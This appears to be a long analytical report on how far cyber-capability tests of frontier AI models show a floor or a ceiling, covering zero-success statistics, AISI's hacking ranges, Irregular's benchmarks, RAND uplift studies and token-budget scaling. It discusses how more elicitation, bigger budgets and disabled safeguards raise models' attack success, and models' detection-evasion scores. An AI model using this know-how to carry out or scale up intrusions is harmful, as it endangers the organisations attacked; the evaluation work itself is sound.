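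Developers still make ceiling claims for models that are behind the leaders, such as Beam and Code World Model. OpenAI claimed that the GPT-5.6 models fall below its Critical cyber level, but it has no higher level, so it cannot make a similar claim for Astra. Developers of open-weight models are less able to rely on safeguards instead, because anyone who downloads a model can train its refusals away. They also cannot recall the model if someone later builds a scaffold that takes it past the supposed ceiling. The argument that an open-weight model lacks a capability therefore has to hold against future methods as well as present ones, which requires a larger margin than for a model its developer can withdraw.

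## The case that the tests show only a floor

Adding a margin to test results for future methods means guessing about techniques nobody has invented yet. People who regard the results as a floor doubt that anyone can make this guess reliably. They think a model that failed under the evaluator's conditions might still succeed under an attacker's.

### OpenAI's lower bound

In the best-known statement of this view, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as only a lower bound, even though it designs its tests to approximate everything the attackers it has in mind could get out of a model, using the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available. Its reason is that scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. Users can learn to get more from a released model even if it stays unchanged, so a ceiling that was correct on the day of the test may be wrong a year later.

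That policy dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has since begun to revise it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI repeats the idea almost word for word in its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It also writes in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that further prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction and different scaffolds might bring out more capability than OpenAI or its outside testers saw.

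*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a mathematical model of this kind of testing. The model also starts from the assumption that the highest level of danger a test reveals is a lower bound on how dangerous the system is.

### Average and best-case performance

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks and runs, but a model's danger may depend on the best it can do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that the two need different tests. Measuring an average takes a large sample, while finding the best case takes enough money and help to get the model past incidental obstacles, such as a crashed server, a refusal or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots). Someone supervising one long test can clear these obstacles by hand, but doing so across hundreds of tasks is impractical,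 as is giving each task a large budget. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one experiment in which Claude models built a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the approach on a harmless task, asking a system running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, with five human interventions. Four dealt with Apple's own rules or a software crash. The fifth was needed because the model had lost track of login details the researchers had given it. Benchmark designers automating this test would have had to remove the other four obstacles or count them against the model. An attacker using a model can step in as the researchers did.

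Kapoor and colleagues call this "upper-bound elicitation", but a success of this kind raises the floor rather than setting a ceiling. It shows what the model can do with a certain amount of help, and someone with more money or skill might get further. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that one success is weak evidence of how the model would do on a typical attempt, and they recommend reporting success rates in relation to cost.

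Whether the average or the best case matters more depends on the attack. The average matters more to a criminal who needs the model to break into a thousand different companies. But one who wants an exploit for a popular browser needs the model to succeed only once, because an exploit is software the criminal can reuse until someone fixes the flaw.

### What a string of failures rules out

The 3/*n* rule for a model that fails all *n* of its runs is an approximation. The exact 95% limit is the success rate *p* at which the chance of failing every run is 5%:

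*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of bound in 1983. The exact formula is better for small samples. After 12 failures, it gives a limit of 22%, while the approximation gives 25%.

The table shows the limit for different numbers of failed runs. The last column shows how an attacker would do in 1,000 tries if the model's true success rate equaled that limit.

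| Failed runs, with no successes | Upper limit on success rate per run | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | almost 100% |
| 350 | 0.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

If the true success rate per attempt is at the limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluator did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, however large the test was. To bring that chance down to 1%, the evaluator has to make about 300 times as many attempts as the attacker. Anthropic paid roughly $11 a run in its first Firefox test. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost the attacker $11,000, and the evaluator would have to spend over $3 million.

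These are worst cases, and the true rate may be zero. But a test can easily miss a low rate. A model that succeeds on 0.5% of runs would fail all 350 runs of a test about one time in six, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

Kaur argues that a clean result still has some value. Kaur's examples concern prompts that may draw harmful answers from a chatbot, but the arithmetic also applies to hacking runs. A test of 520 independent trials with no harmful answer can provide good evidence against a common behaviour but almost none against a rare one. It favours a true rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by nearly 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

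### Attacks with several steps

Because complete successes are rare, evaluators sometimes divide a long task into steps and start the model from a prepared position at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be concluded if the model fails every time, which depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

Suppose an attack has four steps, and a model has a one in ten chance of passing a step on each try. The attacker can make 100 tries, each at a single step. The model has less than a 1% chance of finishing the attack if every failure sends it back to the beginning, because it then needs four successes in a row. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is over 99%.

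Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attack attempts a test result can cover, depending on whether the attacker keeps progress after a failure. Suppose the evaluator records ten failures at each of the four steps and wants to be 97.5% confident that the chance of a complete attack is no more than 1%. The results support that claim for up to 169 tries if each failure erases all progress, but for only ten if the attacker keeps it all. Real break-ins probably fall between these cases, since an intruder may keep a stolen password after a failed step but lose it if the defenders notice.

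The calculation also assumes that at every point in a real attack, whatever has happened before, the model's chance of passing the next step is no higher than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the test does not check it.

### Different tasks behind one number

The simple formula for zero successes assumes that every run has the same chance of success. Anthropic's first Firefox test did not meet that condition because the researchers pointed the model at different flaws and gave it different hints. Two of the runs also succeeded, so the formula does not apply directly. Even if all 350 runs had failed, the limit of 0.9% would have applied only to the average success rate across that mix of flaws and hints.

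An average can hide a serious weakness. In a test with 30 flaws and 12 runs on each, a model might be able to exploit one flaw in a tenth of its attempts and the others never. All 360 runs would then have a 28% chance of failing, in which case the evaluator would report a success rate below about 0.8%. That would be correct, since the average is 0.3%. But an attacker who concentrated on the one exploitable flaw would have an 88% chance of success within 20 tries. The 12 failed runs on that flaw rule out only success rates above 22%.

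Runs can also fail for the same reason. If the scaffold garbles a command that every successful attack needs, every run will fail, and the evaluator will learn nothing more about the model after the first failure. The limit from the formula would still drop with each new run.

### What more runs cannot cover

Kaur argues that a model's success rate also depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how the evaluator samples the runs, so it is not a property of the model alone.

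The token budget is the simplest case. Suppose a model needs fifty commands to break into the bookshop, and the evaluator stops each run after forty. A thousand runs would produce a thousand failures, and the formula would put the success rate below 0.3%. That bound is correct for forty-command runs, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who allows sixty.

Changing the scaffold can have a similar effect, for instance if the old one discards notes the model needs later. A different task may suit the model better even if people find it harder. A human helper can supply the one step the model keeps missing. Further training changes the model, so the earlier runs tested a different system from the one the attacker is using. OpenAI promised in its original framework to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, but according to the 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,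 the company ignored that part.

The strict floor view follows if the question is whether a model could succeed under any procedure at all. Kaur calculates that when even a capable model would rarely succeed, failures barely change the odds that the model is capable, no matter how many there are. A single reproducible success is strong evidence that it is capable, if false positives are rare.

The same mathematics supports improving elicitation before adding more runs. Suppose an elicitation procedure succeeds nine times in ten when a model is dangerous and one time in ten when it is not. A single failure is then 9 to 1 evidence that the model is safe. Kaur estimates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 trials to provide as much evidence about a behaviour with a rate of 0.1%. The success rates are Kaur's illustrations, however. An evaluator would have to measure them on models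 whose abilities are already known, and a new model might respond differently.

### Whether anyone can decide with only a floor

The best reply to the view that tests show only a floor is that developers cannot use it to make decisions. A developer that gave no weight to the tests a model failed would have to treat even its weakest model as Critical.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepts that tests give a lower bound on a model's ability, but proposes adding a safety buffer to get an upper bound, similar to the margin in an inability argument. It criticizes OpenAI for not mentioning such a buffer. OpenAI does promise "appropriate safety margins" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but gives no figure. The same section says some tests "can help rule out" that a model has reached a new threshold, so OpenAI does not strictly hold that tests show only a lower bound.

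OpenAI has calculated an allowance of this kind for one source of error. In a 60-question test of biological knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly but refused many other questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%, past the 80% mark set by human experts. This works because the evaluator can count the refusals and so knows the most they could add to the score. A margin for better elicitation has to rest on judgment, because it must allow for scaffolds that don't exist yet.

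A developer can sometimes act without a ceiling on a model's ability, as OpenAI did when it tightened security around Astra before it had proof that the model was Critical. But this policy was useful only because OpenAI had been willing to rate earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical. A company that could never rule out that a model was Critical would have had no reason to treat Astra differently from earlier models.

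The reply therefore refutes the claim that a model's test failures give a developer no information about its limits. But it does not show that any particular margin is large enough, and the industry has little agreement on how to choose one. When Stelling and colleagues combined the best practices of all 12 companies they reviewed, the result scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of their four areas.

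This kind of judgment is easier to defend if the developer says in advance what would overturn it. OpenAI says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. For a claim about hacking ability, one such condition should be that a new scaffold clearly outperforms the one used in the test.

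## The case that sandboxed tests overstate the danger, and what harder tests show

Tests that are much easier than a real attack give the best evidence of inability, because a model that fails them would probably fail at the attack too. But the easier the test, the less a success proves about real attacks. People who think the tests overstate the danger start from this problem, and they can point to many examples in published test designs.

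### What a practice target leaves out

In the bookshop task, the evaluator created the flaw herself, so there was always something to find. A real shop may have no flaw that exposes its orders. The evaluator's shop also had no owner watching for intruders. Suppose a real owner had a one in twenty chance of noticing each of the model's forty or so commands, and cut the connection as soon as she noticed one. All forty would then go unnoticed only about 13% of the time (0.95^40).

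Most published tests share some of these gaps. Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, left out the browser sandbox, and switching the safeguards on cut two models' scores to zero. Together, such gaps can greatly reduce how often a model succeeds. Suppose half of real targets have a flaw the model could use, and the protections missing from the test, the defenders, and the public model's refusals would each stop half of the remaining attacks. A model that scored 80% in the test would then succeed 5% of the time. These fractions are invented, but anyone who reads the 80% as a forecast is assuming that none of these obstacles matters.

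Sceptics also cite evidence from outside the laboratory, and Epoch AI reviewed their arguments in June. Some argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been released without causing a catastrophe, even though it matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. But some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. A better argument came from curl, a heavily audited code library. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better at finding flaws than earlier tools. However, those tools reportedly included several AI scanners, which had probably found most of the flaws already. The curl test was also about finding flaws, whereas Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype.

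For most of 2026, attack figures also supported the sceptics' view. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described the same gap in early November. By the end of that month, the gap had begun to close. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on digital security, reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

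That fits a modest version of the sceptics' view, in which AI mostly increases the number of attacks on poorly defended targets. It doesn't show what the strongest models could do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted access to them. Evaluators needed harder tests to find that out.

### The Last Ones

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a 32-step range that simulates an attack on a company network, in which the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scoring, which groups the steps into nine milestones so that evaluators can credit partial progress. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16.

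The range is much like the soft targets that sceptics complain about. The AI Security Institute (AISI) planted a route through it, the network had no defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI said the lack of defences and penalties made its ranges easier than real networks. It also warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, and promised to build hardened ones.

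A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, though ten runs are too few to show a real improvement on the first version's three successes. It also finished Cooling Tower, the industrial range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs, which showed that AISI was right to be cautious about the first version's failure there.

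Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic had given its partners on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's first figures understated the ability of the model that people were using, even though they came from tests on an easy target.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its security architecture. AISI published the results on 1 December, and Zorz (2026) gives a detailed account in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

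Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research sections have separate systems for managing accounts. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on individual computers looks for signs of attack. AISI did not plant a route to the goal, so it could not be sure that a model would find one.

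Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login for the company's systems. AISI asked it to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section but did not tell it how.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
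| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of infrastructure problems. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In a post that Constantin quotes, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The formula for a string of failures also works for a string of successes. After 12 successes in 12 runs, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is above 78% (0.05^(1/12)), so chance is a poor explanation for the result. But every run attacked the same network, so the runs provide much less evidence about what share of other hardened networks the model could breach.

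The way the models worked is also evidence against the sceptics. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Models that relied on following a trail laid by the test's designers should have got stuck here.

### How hardened the network really was

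A misconfigured router in the range gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to block them. Zero Energy therefore did not properly test whether a model could get in from outside, and a sceptic can fairly say that the network was less hardened than its designers believed.

However, the mistake was accidental. Specialists who had spent five months trying to secure the network missed it, and ordinary companies make similar mistakes. It also wasn't enough to compromise the whole network, since GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and never solved it.

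Two other gaps made the task easier. AISI switched off a Windows feature that helps protect login details, because it worked poorly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company that patched promptly and used every available protection would have been a harder target, though it is impossible to say how much harder.

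The effect of some differences is less clear. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, which AISI says is unusual today. It also has no real users and no ageing equipment. A larger network takes longer to explore, but it also has more places to look for a mistake. Real employees reuse passwords and open attachments they shouldn't, and old systems often go without updates. In these respects a real company might be easier to attack than the range.

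The most serious gap is that the range had automated protection but no security team, and no person or AI system responding to alerts. The results therefore do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do harm in a live network. Half of GPT-6 Astra's solves took longer than 42 hours, which would have given a competent security team plenty of time to notice something odd. The test also had a narrow goal, which was to prove control of some computers. That is an important step in an attack, but a criminal would still have to steal the research, or lock the company out of it, without losing that control.

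AISI also ran the tests with safeguards off, so the results do not describe the released models. That does not mean the tests exaggerated the underlying models' ability.

Other limitations suggest that the results understate the models' hacking ability. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz notes its view that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results.

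### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published. Peter Haigh argues in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the leading models' progress changes the risks for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's warning against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

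The NCSC makes a weaker claim about ordinary networks. It says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet official security standards. It adds that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. This is a judgment, and the NCSC doesn't estimate how many networks are at risk. But it seems reasonable, because the models that accidentally reached real organisations during tests in the summer mostly got in by basic means.

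The agency also expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities during 2027, since AISI's work suggests they trail the leading models by four to six months. It advises organisations to take whatever they can off the public internet, to patch the rest within hours instead of days, and to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. This advice makes sense even if Zero Energy overstated the danger somewhat. Most of it is familiar, and following it also improves protection against human attackers.

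### Tests on real products

A simulated network contains only what its designers thought to include. Irregular, the company that tested Reflection AI's Beam, has tried to avoid this problem by testing models on real products. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of phones, databases, online services and other current systems that the company runs in its own laboratory. The systems keep their normal defences where the set-up allows. Irregular plants no vulnerabilities in them and does not tell the model where to look. It sets the starting position and the goal, and hides a flag that the model can recover only by achieving that goal.

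GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the harder test's 197 challenges, or just under 10%, in the first published results. The same model solved each of Irregular's 22 smaller, self-contained tasks at least once. This supports the sceptics, because the easier suite alone would have overstated what Sol could do to real products.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then compared Sol with its successor on a later set of 226 challenges. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. Irregular advises against comparing results from different versions of the benchmark, because the challenges change as software makers fix flaws. The meaningful baseline for Astra's 86 is therefore 34, not the earlier 19. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty before the models tried them.

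| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did no worse on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. The predictions of difficulty are evidently rough, which is unsurprising when nobody knows beforehand what flaws a product contains. They were accurate at the highest level, Elite, where neither model solved any challenges. Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

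Astra's failure on 140 of the 226 challenges is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can choose the targets on which the model does well, and a flaw in a popular product affects everyone who uses it. For example, Astra found and exploited an unknown flaw in what was then the latest release of a widely used database system. Keeping software up to date does not always help. In a test by Irregular, Sol exploited a flaw within five hours of the developers fixing it in their code, and the fixed version did not reach users for another four days.

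Even this benchmark sometimes leaves out a protection. When Astra took over the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages, Irregular had switched off the browser sandbox. Anthropic's Firefox test also ran without one.

Irregular's conclusion about hardened targets seems to conflict with OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra and its report of working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system, but both companies' findings can be true. Human experts led OpenAI's assessments and may have got more out of the model than Irregular's standard runs did. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened". The usual objections to treating failures as a ceiling also apply to the zero in the Elite row.

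Irregular's other large benchmark, CyScenarioBench, tests whether a model can carry out a long attack from planning to completion and recover from mistakes. Sol succeeded in 27% of its attempts and Astra in 59%, and Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. Models that were strong on short tasks used to tend to lose track of long ones, which gave sceptics a good argument that sandboxed tests overstated the danger. When Irregular first tested Sol, it still found the model unreliable at many kinds of complete operation. Astra's score and the Zero Energy results make that argument much weaker.

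Defenders have found that some of these skills carry over to working systems. In a two-week project, AISI used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. A UK government case study, *When AI leaves the lab* (2026), describes similar trials on government systems. The best results came when staff gave models narrow tasks within a structured process and an expert checked anything important. These trials are weaker evidence about attackers, who don't usually have the owner's cooperation, but they show that the models can find faults that nobody planted as a test.

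### People working with models

In most of these tests the model works alone, but many real attackers would use it as an assistant. Two studies by the research organisation RAND show that these two uses can produce quite different results.

AISI commissioned the first, a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three simulated attacks from beginning to end. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

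The models made little measurable difference. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI access was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds, but the estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the people with AI access ran into refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times.

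A test of a model working alone would have missed most of this, because it can't show whether a novice knows what to ask for, recognises a useful answer or gives up. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. They interpret this help as a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. They recommend making studies of people and models working together a standard part of testing.

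This briefly looked like strong evidence that autonomous tests exaggerate the threat from unskilled attackers, until RAND reran the same challenges with Claude Code, a publicly available tool that lets Claude run commands by itself. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts without any real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

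The second study was not a randomised trial, and it changed both the models and how they were used, so it can't show which mattered more. In at least one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore. Many attempts in the first study failed at the point where a person had to understand the model's advice and act on it, whereas in the second study the model did the work itself. RAND also used a public product, whose usual safeguards did not prevent these attacks, although the challenges were much easier than Zero Energy.

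The first study therefore supports only the narrower point that a model's score when it works alone can overstate how much it helps a person who uses it as a chatbot. This is little reassurance about someone who can install an agent and let it run. Neither of the two studies nor Zero Energy measured what a skilled attacker could achieve with a model.

### Attacks that someone is watching

Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out whatever defenders gain from AI. They want future tests to include active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They acknowledge that such tests are complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

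Real organisations differ a great deal in how well they detect intruders. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sent human experts to attack two organisations that run essential services. The experts gained a high level of control over both networks. One organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the other noticed nothing. Two organisations are far too few to estimate how often defenders catch an intruder, but the exercises show that a test range without a security team can sometimes be realistic.

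The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Irregular's tests of evasion, in which a model has to avoid detection by security and monitoring tools. Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. On the same suite, Astra's score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%, and its success on long scenarios more than doubled. The changes that made Astra much better at breaking in apparently did little to help it stay hidden. The tasks are small and self-contained, so they can't show how likely a model is to evade a good security team, but they do measure evasion, which Zero Energy left out.

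The remaining case that sandboxed tests overstate the danger therefore rests mainly on detection. The claims that the strongest models need a planted route, or can attack only toy systems, are no longer plausible. But a model that can take over an unwatched network in 15 hours may still fail against a team that notices it in the second hour, and we can't estimate from the Zero Energy results how often that would happen. Organisations without such a team can take little reassurance from this argument.

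## How much more further elicitation reveals

A ceiling based on failed runs is only as reliable as the evaluator's elicitation. Evaluators can check it by testing the same model again with more effort and seeing whether its score rises. When researchers have done this, scores have usually risen, sometimes enormously. The extra effort can mean more runs, a larger token budget, better tools, hints, further training or help from a person. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

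### Low scores that did not last

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark whose tasks included finding and exploiting flaws in the way small programs handle memory. Models did poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. Each model had to answer immediately after reading a program, without writing out its reasoning or running any code. Their own scaffold, Project Naptime, let the model do both.

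*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., December 2024) reports a 95% success rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a hacking competition for school students. Earlier studies had reported 29%, 40% and 72%. The team, from the research group Palisade, used well-known prompting methods, extra tools and five attempts per task.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, May 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a small open-weight model with the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The Princeton-led team used no stronger model and no outside expertise.

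The fairest comparisons from these studies keep the model the same. The table mentions buffer overflows, which are flaws that let input extend past the memory reserved for it.

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | GPT-4 Turbo | 5% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, other memory flaws | GPT-4 Turbo | 12% | 55% |
| InterCode-CTF | GPT-4o | 26 of 85 tasks | 79 of 85 tasks |
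| InterCode-CTF | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 58% | over 81% |

More runs account for part of these gains, because the later scores count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Extra runs explain little of the buffer-overflow result. Under the original rules, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 20% with 20 runs, while a single run in Naptime scored 71%. GPT-4o went from 26 tasks to 43 when it got ten attempts with the basic scaffold, but it solved 79 in five attempts with the better one.

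Some of the headline figures overstate the gains. Glazunov and Brand first measured 76% on the other memory flaws, then noticed that some of the programs contained an accidental shortcut. The table gives the result without it. Palisade's 95% looks better than it should beside the earlier studies because those studies used different models and Palisade left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were unavailable. The study that reported 72% counted all 100 tasks.

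Turtayev and colleagues' agent may also have recalled some flags from its training data. When they told it to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. But GPT-4o's training was the same before and after the scaffold changed, so memorization probably explains little of the increase.

Repeated attempts help most when failure has no consequences for the attacker. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets that keep a record of failures, such as a login page that locks the account. A small budget produced larger gains on the targets that can be reset. Writing a browser exploit falls into this group, since the attacker can practise on a private copy of the browser.

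These were easy tasks, and the models are now very old. Evaluators have also had time to learn from the results, so their tests may underestimate models by less today. And a conclusion can hold even when the score behind it is badly wrong. Even after Naptime's perfect score on buffer overflows, Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to the daily work of security researchers. Meta's practical judgment therefore still held for the time being, although it had underestimated the models by a factor of 20 on that test.

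### Larger token budgets

Until late 2025, evaluators had reason to keep runs short. Models lost track of what they had tried and rarely recovered from serious mistakes, so a larger budget mostly just increased the cost. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this stopped being true of the leading models in November 2025.

AISI and Irregular each tested older and newer models on a selection of their private tasks, with unusually large budgets of 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. (In a turn, the model acts once and sees the result.) Both generations did better with larger budgets, but the newer models gained more. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, and solved some tasks for the first time. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million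 to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, *b*. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. The formula must eventually fail because no success rate can pass 100%, but it doesn't show where the curve will bend.

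Each further point costs more than the last, because going from 25 million tokens to 50 million adds no more points than going from 1 million to 2 million did. The cost is still small for an attacker with one target. With a 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 a run on average and always less than $60. Evaluators pay much more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each.

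Irregular has proposed a measure called cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the token budget for each run increases, this cost falls at first because more runs succeed, then rises once most of the tokens go to runs that fail. The lowest point is a sensible estimate of what an attack would cost. However, the model may solve more tasks at higher budgets, and a valuable target could justify the expense, so the lowest point is a poor guide to the most the model can do.

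Success also rose with the logarithm of the token budget in longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and a seven-step industrial range. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. AISI stresses that raising the budget takes no particular technical skill.

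Opus 4.6, for example, completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and the AI Security Institute later reported an average of 16 with up to 100 million. That is a large gain in partial progress, but the best run by any of the seven models stopped at step 22. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

Evaluators sometimes knowingly accept an understated score. To compare models over several years, AISI estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model completes with a given reliability. It caps each run at 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, says that the cap makes these estimates understate what the models can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the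 six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the leading models' horizon from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably rough, because in May the longest task in AISI's collection took an expert 12 hours, and the uncapped models did so well that AISI could not calculate a horizon at all. Apparent progress is also faster with the larger budget, with the horizon doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91, so a small fixed budget understates each new model's ability by more than it did the last one's.

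### Why a curve can go flat

If a model's score stopped rising as the budget grew, the evaluator would have the beginnings of a ceiling. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by AISI researchers from June 2026, looks for such plateaus on seven benchmarks, two of them about hacking. It measures the slope of the curve at the largest budget tested, *B*:

slope = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

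Here *y*(*B*) is the score with the full budget, in percent, and *y*(*B*/2) is the score with half of it. Dividing the difference by log₁₀ 2 gives the slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The study treats a curve as nearly flat if its slope is below one point.

By this test, all ten models that attempted AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the test is easy to pass. With five runs per task, or 355 in total, a model needed only two successes in the second half of the budget to count as improving. The 8% of tasks that AISI's models solved only after 10 million tokens are better evidence that the late gains matter.

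On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low level, apparently because it could not get any further. The newest, a newer version of Mythos Preview, levelled off near the top of the range, where it had little left to gain. The earlier version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April was still improving at 100 million tokens.

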